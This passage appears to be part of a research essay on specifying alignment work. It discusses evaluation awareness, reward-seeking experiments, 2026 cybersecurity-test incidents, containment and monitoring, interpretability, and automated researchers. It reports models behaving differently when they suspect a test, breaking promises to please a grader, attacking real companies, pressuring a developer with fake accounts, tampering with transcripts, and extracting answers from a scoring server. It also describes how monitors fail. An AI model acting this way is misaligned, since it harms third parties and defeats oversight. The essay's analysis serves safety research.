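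A little algebra shows when this matters. Suppose that a model breaks the rules at a rate *p* when it suspects a test and at a rate *q* when it does not. It suspects a test in a fraction *a* of test cases and a fraction *b* of real cases. If the two sets of cases are otherwise alike, then

real rate − test rate = (*a* − *b*)(*q* − *p*).

An evaluation score carries over to real use if the model is equally suspicious of being tested in both settings, or if that suspicion does not change its behavior.

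Suppose, as an extreme case, that the model suspects a test in 96% of test cases and in no real ones, and that it always behaves well when suspicious. Then a test rate of 3.1% comes entirely from the remaining 4% of cases, and the real rate is 0.031/0.04, or about 78%. If suspicion makes no difference, the real rate is 3.1%. The 78% isn't an estimate of the real rate, because the 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests and a model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is. But the test score alone is compatible with any real rate between 3.1% and 78%. The real rate could even be lower than 3.1%, since a model that thinks nothing around it is real may see no harm in breaking rules during a test.

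To correct for suspicion, a buyer would need to know how much it changes the model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic has published only part of this. Its reviewers used tools that read a model's internal states, and found that awareness of testing was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether this made the choices better or worse, or by how much. The objection seems fair. In the terms above, Anthropic has given some idea of *a* but very little of *q* − *p*.

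Suspicion may also be highest where it causes testers the most trouble, in the scenarios that bear most directly on loss of control. In an earlier model, Mythos Preview, it rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and about working with great autonomy, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

This is a serious problem for a program with a fixed pass mark. If each new model is better at recognising tests, the same score on the same test will be weaker evidence every year.

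### Models that try to please the grader

A model can also score misleadingly well because training has taught it to please its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking. Their paper *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) defines it as the degree to which a model conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

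Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a well-aligned model behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. One copy's documents implied that the grader preferred one style of code and users another, while the other copy's implied the reverse. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the results.

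The styles were trivial, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks, so neither was correct. *R*₁ is how often the model uses double quotation marks when it believes that the grader likes them and users do not, and *R*₂ is how often it does so when it believes the opposite. The difference *R*₁ − *R*₂ shows whether the model follows the grader's preference or the users', and it is positive when the model follows the grader's.

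The documents had to describe a grader whose wishes conflicted with someone else's. In early trials they described only one party's wishes, and models tended to assume that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model that adopted the grader's style might then have been trying to help its users. There was also good reason to train the beliefs in rather than state them in the prompt, since a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test. The documents covered only what each party wanted, not how AI models behave, so that the model could not simply copy a described reaction.

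Before using the method on OpenAI's models, the researchers checked it on three versions of an open model that they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones. When the researchers set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little.

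In another experiment, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The documents implied either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
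|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the earlier snapshot's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the later snapshot's odds by nearly 70.

These snapshots are not the models people use, and developers normally add safety training. The coding results also varied between evaluations, and Højmark and colleagues claim to have measured reward-seeking only in the kinds of task they tested. They also cannot rule out that something else in the documents favoured one side. Still, the late snapshot could have looked very honest or very dishonest, depending on which behaviour it predicted the grader would reward.

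This gives a director another reason not to pay teams just for better alignment scores. Training against each failure might not help, because the model could learn what that grader rewards without becoming more honest elsewhere. The experiment suggests a better kind of test, which compares how the same model behaves under opposite beliefs. But running it requires retraining the model, so outsiders would need much more access than for an ordinary benchmark.

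### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several models attacked real computer systems during capability tests in which their task was to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. OpenAI disclosed an incident involving Hugging Face on 21 July, and nine days later Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three more. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident of its own, which had happened the previous January.

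All four of Anthropic's incidents came from exercises built by the same outside partner. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target.

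Anthropic at first attributed the attacks to the models' belief that everything was simulated, because Mythos 5 had repeatedly written this in its reasoning. It retracted that explanation in September. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the task history, they were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The researchers also replayed the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model read the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

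The incidents were an accidental check on Anthropic's alignment tests, which had not indicated that Mythos 5 might behave this badly. The testers had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real.

The alignment tests also failed to settle which of two versions of Mythos 5 Anthropic should release. Anthropic had trained only one of them on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure rather than getting round an obstacle. The version without this training scored slightly worse, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable. The company now thinks that leaving out the training was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Both versions might well have met a contract that required a new model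 to score about as well as the last one.

Afterwards, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The ranking is useful, but the rates are hard to interpret because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often such impossible tasks arise in real use. In every harmful run, the model had also concluded, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way, so the results don't show whether it would attack a real company.

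The AI Security Institute also had an incident, after it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one run it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but the two organisations disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the competing explanations as better training and greater awareness of being evaluated. A central body could not safely release money on the basis of an improvement if two expert teams cannot agree on what it means.

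### More realistic tests and checks on internal states

Defenders of alignment tests have two main replies, one for each factor in the equation above. Testers can make a test harder to distinguish from real use, which reduces *a* − *b*. Or they can find out how much suspicion changes a model's behaviour, which is *q* − *p*.

OpenAI is trying to make its tests more realistic. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), test environments need realistic data and realistic responses from tools, because inconsistencies can reveal that the model is being tested. Anthropic is adding tests that run for thousands of steps, include impossible tasks or involve several agents. These should help, and an engineer can build them to order. But the level of realism needed keeps changing, because a more capable model may notice details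 that the last one missed. Real use is the most realistic test, but the 2026 incidents show the danger of testing there.

Developers can also monitor models as they run. OpenAI does this during training and when its own staff use the models, and the Institute for Security and Technology wants oversight to shift from tests before release towards gradual release and live monitoring. Monitoring largely avoids the problem of making tests realistic, though it finds some failures only after they have begun.

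Checks on a model's internal states could reveal that it suspects a test even when it doesn't say so. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that such checks found unspoken suspicion in about 29% of Mythos Preview's transcripts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model has sections on both measuring and inhibiting this unspoken awareness. If researchers could reliably suppress suspicion and then rerun a test, they could estimate *q* directly. But they would have to show that they hadn't also suppressed something else, such as the model's general caution.

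Deciding whether a test result applies to real use is still a matter of judgement. Anthropic's alignment researchers ask whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in deployment, and whether the model would behave there as it did in the audit. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview depended partly on a judgement that the model was not good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. Such judgements may well be right, but outsiders cannot check them as they could check a count of rediscovered software flaws.

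### Why containment looks well-posed

Containment and monitoring start from the narrower question of whether a particular system could cause a particular harm under particular safeguards. To answer it, testers need a list of harms, a description of the safeguards, and an estimate of what the system can do. They can assume the worst about the system's values, so the work can be ordered without a theory of what those values are.

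This replaces much of the alignment question with a question about capability, which is easier to test. It also matters less if a model suspects it is being tested, because testers can openly ask the model, or human experts, to try to get through a barrier. The model might still hold back, but the test no longer depends on convincing it that nobody is watching.

OpenAI published a requirement of this kind in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An outsider with access could test this by repeatedly starting a job, ordering a halt at a random moment, and timing how long the output takes to stop. If it took less than 35 seconds in all of 300 trials, the outsider could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such halts take longer.

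Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the agents are doing. A thousand agents that each take an action every five seconds would take 7,000 actions before they stopped. That may be tolerable if they are editing files in a sandbox, but not if they are sending payments. A director can at least make this calculation and then order a system that stops them faster.

The 35 seconds are counted only from when someone gives the order. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of activity, and the company took months to find the one from January. So a halt requirement also needs a detection requirement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment. The classifier blocks such an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A contract could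 specify what share of staged attempts it must catch, how quickly the alert must arrive, and how many false alarms it may raise.

Containment work is also fairly easy to divide. Separate teams can build the isolation, the monitors and the halt system, then test them together on recorded incidents. Anthropic tested several of its safeguards in a similar way. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. An existing check on agents' actions would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's actions in the third incident. The 7% is a poor result, but it is a definite problem that a director could assign to a team.

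The AI Security Institute's response to its own incident also resembled a small directed program. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and committed to three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while tests run, and a review of how it designs them. The incident report came out in early August. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had made all three changes and could resume most of its testing. It is hard to imagine a similar list for "make the model honest". The institute built the safeguards it listed, but that doesn't show they will hold against a more capable model.

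### What containment leaves open

A containment test covers only the harms listed in its specification. "The model must not reach the internet" is easy to check, but a model could also cause harm through the work people asked it to do. Anthropic's risk report on Mythos Preview mentions that a model might alter the results of AI safety research. A sandbox would not prevent this, because researchers want the results to leave the sandbox. The researchers would have to judge whether the work was sound, which is a fuzzy task.

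Answering the question also requires testers to know how capable the system is. If they underestimate it, they may approve a safeguard that the system can defeat. Each approval should therefore apply to a named model with named tools, and lapse when either changes. This condition is ordinary in engineering, but it could become expensive if developers release a stronger model every few months.

Monitoring is the least settled part. Developers commonly use one AI model to review another's actions and written reasoning, so monitoring depends on informative reasoning and a reliable reviewer. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster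 than the institute had expected. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. A director can order a monitor that catches 99% of a fixed set of recorded attacks, but the next model may misbehave in ways the set does not include.

Someone must also put the safeguards in place correctly every time. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That supports containment, because a simple barrier would have worked where alignment training failed. The incidents also show how a routine mistake can undermine a sound design, and why Anthropic wants its models to behave well when other protections fail.

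The strictest containment also makes a model less useful. As O'Rahilly and Kaviani observe, each permission makes an agent more useful but increases the possible consequences of a mistake. A laboratory can keep a model off the internet during training and testing, but customers want agents that can read their email, change their code and spend their money. Few would buy an agent that could do none of this. Once a developer grants those permissions, the agent can cause many more kinds of harm, and its safety depends more on how it behaves.

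## Can interpretability research be given a definite goal?

Anyone who lets an agent read their email and spend their money would like to know what it is trying to do, not just what it has done. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces its output, might eventually let them find out. Researchers began with a very ambitious goal, but since 2025 the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved to more modest ones.

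### Taking a network apart

In a 2021 passage quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), Elhage and colleagues set out the original goal of reverse engineering the computations inside language models, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped this would explain the safety problems of existing models, and perhaps even let researchers anticipate those of models not yet built.

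This work, called mechanistic interpretability, has succeeded on some very small networks. One model learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. In effect, it treated each number as an angle and added by rotating, rather than carrying digits as a person might. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect, so they could not have relied on looking for one they already knew.

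Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with 29 authors from companies, universities and nonprofits, divide reverse engineering into three steps:

1. Split the network into simpler parts.
2. Propose what each part does and how the parts interact.
3. Check whether the proposals are right, and go back if they are not.

Neurons are the obvious parts to start with. Each is a small unit that combines many inputs into one number, called an activation. But many neurons seemed to have several unrelated functions. In one image model, for example, researchers found a neuron that became active for pictures of cats' faces and also for pictures of car fronts.

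The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts. Their activations define a point on a plane, so the network can give each concept its own direction, 120 degrees from the others. To check for a concept, we measure how far the point lies along that concept's direction. If only one concept is present, its reading is 1 and the other two are −½, so we get the right answer by ignoring negative readings. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and every reading is 0, as if no concept were present. The arrangement therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together, and at least one neuron responds to several of them.

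Researchers built sparse autoencoders to undo this packing. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that learns to reproduce the original network's activations from a long list of "features", only a few of which can be active at once. People or AI systems then name each feature by looking at the text that activates it. Researchers trace how features combine by changing one and observing the effect on the others and on the output.

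### What would have counted as finishing?

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. This definition leaves unclear when a network has been understood well enough. A modest improvement in controlling a model would meet the second part of the definition, while the first part may be out of reach for a large model. An account of a network must also be simple enough to use, since a perfect copy of the network would predict everything it does without helping anyone understand it. The field has no agreed measure of this simplicity.

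One possible test of an explanation is to substitute it for the part of the model it explains. When researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power. A director could order a team to raise that to 99%, but the team could easily improve the score by adding more features. At the extreme, the list would have a separate feature for every example, making it useless as an explanation despite its excellent score.

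It is also hard to tell whether a feature's description is right. In one experiment, people looked at text that strongly activated a given direction inside BERT, an early language model, and said what the direction meant. Their answers differed greatly depending on which collection of text the examples came from. Researchers have also run sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and found that the usual scores often fail to distinguish these networks from trained ones.

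Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows that the difficulty persists. Researchers asked a model the colour of grass and found two features that seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature concerned the numerical codes web designers use for colours, and suppressing it changed the answer to a question about the code for green. The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the feature that mattered from ten groups of similar-looking ones. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.446 with the standard descriptions. Adding information about which later features each one affects improved the score only to 0.355.

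Sharkey and colleagues list more basic gaps. They say that researchers have no satisfactory formal definition of a feature and, unlike geneticists with the fruit fly, have not agreed on which networks to study first. Measured against the four conditions, a full account of a large model would probably serve the real aim very well, because it might reveal a hidden objective that no behavioural test would find. But nobody had stated what a finished account would look like, outsiders could check one only for toy networks, and nobody knew how to divide the work because nobody knew what the parts were.

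### Amodei's target for 2027

In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the long-term aim to a brain scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to deceive or seek power.

Detecting most of a model's problems is closer to a goal a director could set, because it specifies a result rather than a state of understanding. It is also close to the real aim, since a developer that could detect most problems could fix some of them and hold back the models it could not fix. The work also divides fairly well, because one team can look for deception while another looks for sabotage.

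This goal only partly meets the first condition. "Reliably" needs a maximum rate of misses and false alarms, "problems" needs a list, and "by 2027" could mean the beginning of the year or the end. "Most" is the hardest word to define because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Suppose that interpretability tools find 40 problems and ordinary testing finds 30, with 20 in common. The tools have found two-thirds of the problems that testing found. If they also found two-thirds of all problems, there are about 60 in total, and 40 is most of them. But this estimate leaves out any kind of problem that neither method can detect, which might include a well-hidden objective.

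Outsiders could test part of the target by planting problems and counting how many the tools find. Amodei's essay describes such an exercise, in which one group at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and several other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. Planting flaws gives the test a known answer, but a tool that finds them may still miss problems that arise by accident.

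### Google DeepMind turns to proxy tasks

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it thought had to be solved for artificial general intelligence to go well. The team said it would measure its progress by experiment.

One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team spent the first half of 2024 improving scores for how well the autoencoders reconstructed a model, and learned little. It learned more when it started asking what the autoencoders were good for. They were useful for suggesting unexpected explanations of a model's behaviour, but much simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

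In Nanda's other example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared perfectly aligned in some tests because it had recognised them as tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt about being tested and a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. This seemed to stop the model from thinking about tests, so they could measure its behaviour again. Nanda points out that the years of work towards near-complete understanding had contributed essentially nothing to this result.

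The team now begins with a distant aim, such as making future models believe they are not being tested, and chooses a proxy task it can study on today's models. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but after a fixed period, ideally two weeks, they look for an objective task that shows whether they have found anything true and useful. If they can't find one, they try something else.

Google DeepMind lists many such tasks in a companion post. For example, researchers can train a model to keep a secret and give the model to other teams, who try to extract the secret from its internal activity. The goal is easy to state, anyone who knows the secret can check the answer, and many teams can work on the same model. As with planted flaws, methods that succeed on this task may not work in real cases.

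Another task is to build probes, which are monitors that check activations the model has already computed for signs of deception or sabotage. Because a probe takes little compute to run, it can be useful even if it is fairly inaccurate. Suppose that agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful, and that a probe catches nine of the ten but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. A slower, more expensive reviewer can then examine about 10,000 actions instead of a million. The probe still misses one harmful action a day, so it cannot be the only safeguard.

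The team also wants to find out why a model did something harmful. A model that adds a security flaw to important monitoring code may be scheming or merely confused, and the developer should respond very differently to each. The team first tried this on an easier case, in which a model had resisted being shut down. The model turned out to be confused about which instructions took priority, and it complied when the researchers made that clear.

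Google DeepMind says that interpretability is good at producing qualitative insights but "weak at being complete or precise", so its team has chosen aims that do not need high-confidence explanations. The team now looks for enough evidence to explain a particular incident, and no longer tries to prove that a model is aligned. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) also quotes the team as saying that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, long chains of reasoning and agents in complicated environments. Most methods study how a model computes a single step, whereas an agent may take thousands.

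### Anthropic shortens its horizon

A year later Anthropic's team described a similar change. It had long aimed to understand networks fully, by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts interact, but this has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

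Its reasons are more urgent than Nanda's. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is becoming less informative because models are getting better at solving problems without writing their reasoning down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also points to the growing number of incidents that need explaining.

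The Hugging Face incident shows how little evidence such an investigation may have. According to Henry, people from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had tampered with parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, apparently because they expected a scorer to read them. Neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions anyone examining the models' internal activity, and the main model was no longer available even to OpenAI's researchers. The investigators therefore had to rely mostly on what the agents had written to work out what the agents were doing.

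Anthropic's new priorities are to detect misalignment that a model does not express in words, to find the causes of unwanted behaviour, and to study more generally how models think and how training shapes them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's tools, which translates a model's internal activity into text. The method trains two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to recover the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate recovery, so the description must carry information about the original activation.

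During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the tool to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they confirmed their findings by other methods. But the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true, so in principle the two copies could pass information through odd wording that a human reader would misunderstand. The reconstruction score is easy to measure and improve, but a high score does not by itself show that people are reading the descriptions correctly.

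Lindsey says that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. So less than a month before 2027 began, Anthropic had probably not met Amodei's target. It had not really abandoned the target, though the team had mainly given up its original route to it. Monitoring for hidden misalignment is much closer to "detecting model problems" than a full reverse engineering would have been.

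### Is the neuron the right unit after all?

While the two teams moved away from full explanation, other researchers reopened the question of what the parts of a network are. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field was wrong to give up on single neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped publish the original evidence for superposition and now thinks it was misread. Almost none of the neurons in the old image model's last layer were easy for people to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were interpretable.

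Cammarata offers a working hypothesis about language models, based on preliminary checks of an open model, Qwen3-32B. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them "poles". Under this hypothesis, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many jobs that seem unrelated have a common history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

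*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, tested written descriptions of neurons in a related model. Given only a neuron's description, an AI judge could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92% of activations at each step increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

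Research from Anthropic's fellowship program further supported the idea in November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. For example, one neuron is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. The two seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". By this measure, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

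These figures measure slightly different things. Cammarata counts jobs, Shone and Dunlap count the concepts that a neuron adds at one moment, and Tigges and colleagues group the roles a neuron plays in the network. Cammarata also says that the 90% depends on where researchers set the threshold for weak activations and on what they count as one thing. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Newer models and better tools may explain much of the change, but because the figures vary so widely, a contract would have to specify the counting method in great detail.

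Making neurons readable would not be enough to make a network readable. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so if only 2% of its poles were unexplained, that would still be some 65,000. Many neurons also act at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token (a word or part of a word) to stay within Goodfire's 2.9% increase in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Someone who spent one second on each of those 286,000 neurons would need more than three days to get through a single token. AI agents could do this much faster, but they would still have to reduce the results to something people could use. The same researchers have not yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure.

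The dispute may make much of interpretability work easier, but it also shows the risk of planning that work in advance. If a national program had set out in early 2024 to map every large model with sparse autoencoders, it would have spent its money on a tool that Nanda's team soon found disappointing for many purposes. The problem the tool was meant to solve may also have been much smaller than people thought.

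### A better target or a smaller one?

On a favourable reading, both teams did what a sensible director would have told them to do. They stopped working towards a result that nobody would know had been achieved, and chose tasks where failure would be clear within months. A monitor's error rate on planted cases is easy to state and check, and different teams can build monitors for different harms.

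The new work can also improve other parts of alignment research. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined "unlearning" methods, which are meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods it tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead, and studying neurons helped show how. A buyer who checked only whether the model scored lower on questions about hacking would have accepted these methods. In the same study, neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a director should also ask whether a simpler tool would be enough.

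On an unfavourable reading, the teams gave up the evidence that alignment needs most. A behavioural test cannot show that a well-behaved model has no hidden objective, and full reverse engineering was one of the few proposals that might have shown this. Researchers who explained a hundred incidents would learn a lot about models that misbehaved visibly, but much less about one that behaved well until it could act on a hidden objective. Wentworth's criticism that researchers drift towards tractable problems seems to apply here, although Nanda's team chose its tasks by working backwards from the dangers it worries about.

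This second reading is right about what is missing, but it overstates what the teams gave up. They never had a test for whether they had reached the original goal. Even with a complete account of the mechanisms, someone would have to decide which of them amounted to an intention to deceive, and people still disagree about how to define that. The new tasks are better targets for a central program, but they apply to particular tools, and nobody has shown how good results on all of them could be combined into a judgement that a model is safe.

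The greater risk is that everyone adopts the shorter horizon. Cammarata spent many months on a question that much of the field considered settled, and a manager who wanted results in two weeks, or even 18 months, might well have refused to fund the work. A central program could reasonably order monitors and investigations now, but it should fund the search for a full account separately, without a deadline, and among groups that disagree about what a network is made of.

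## What do experiments with automated researchers show about which problems are well specified?

A manager can trust a human researcher to work out what a vague goal means, but AI agents that do research by trial and error need a score for every trial. Someone has to turn the goal into a score before the agents can begin. Experiments with these automated alignment researchers therefore show which parts of alignment people can already specify precisely enough to score, and what goes wrong when the score and the goal differ.

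### A weak teacher and a strong student

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train them on tasks where human judgement is often mistaken. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model stands in for the people. The weak model labels examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from the labels. Researchers want the stronger model to perform nearly as well as it would with correct labels, instead of copying the weak model's mistakes.

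In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported giving this problem to nine agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score).

A method scores 0 if the student ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if the student does as well as it would have with correct labels.

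The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a PGR of 0.23 means 64.6% accuracy and 0.97 means 79.4%.

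The comparison favours the agents because they could invent new methods and worked for many more hours, while the two people were tuning known methods. The agents could also submit answers to the test without limit and see each score, so they may have partly fitted their methods to it. But their best method also worked on two other tasks, judging solutions to maths problems and to programming problems, so its success was not limited to the original test. A second method worked on maths but failed on programming because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much worse for code.

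Anthropic then used its ordinary training system to try one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they did not draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, but also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular data and models.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the maths task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so they could ignore the weak teacher. On the programming task, they ran the code instead. Some trained the same model many times with different random starting points and kept the luckiest result.

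In the cleverest trick, agents extracted correct answers from the scoring server. An agent could submit the same predictions twice, changing only its answer to one question, and learn the correct answer from which version scored higher. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure of.

The research team had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the system, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Testing on different data did not always help, because on maths and code some methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the harder test questions.

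The weak-to-strong problem comes close to meeting the first two conditions for a well-posed target, since the score is exact and Anthropic released the code and data so that outsiders could run the experiment. The work is also easy to divide among agents. The third condition is harder to meet. In the experiment, somebody knows the correct labels and can compute the score, but nobody will have those labels when people supervise a system that knows more than they do. They will have to hope that a method that scored well in the small version still works.

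Wen and colleagues also tested how closely to direct the agents. In one team, each agent got a different, loosely described research direction. In another, the agents chose their own. The directed team improved faster and ended with better results, while the undirected agents soon settled on a few approaches. But in smaller trials, giving agents a list of specific ideas drawn up in advance or a fixed sequence of steps worked much worse than giving them loose directions. These results probably fit Polanyi's view of research, though the comparison between directed and undirected agents used only one team of each kind.

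Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimize for without overfitting. For a central program, this would mean that the hardest part of the director's job is specifying the work to be done.

### Ten failures with public benchmarks

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied the same approach to ten failures found in deployed models. They include sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, hallucination, social bias, reward hacking, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Researchers had already published benchmarks for all ten.

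Five agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They started from a literature survey that other agents had prepared. Each agent chose a method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, so that it could not invent a rationale afterwards. A separate AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and submitted it for scoring. It shared the result with the other four agents and began again.

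Each failure had three to five benchmarks that counted towards the score. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions. The researchers kept one further benchmark secret from the agents to check whether an improvement carried over to something new.

For each benchmark the researchers calculated how much of the available improvement a method had achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

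The baseline is the model's score before training, and the optimum is a perfect score of 1. Here is an invented example with three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Baseline | Score after training | Closed fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

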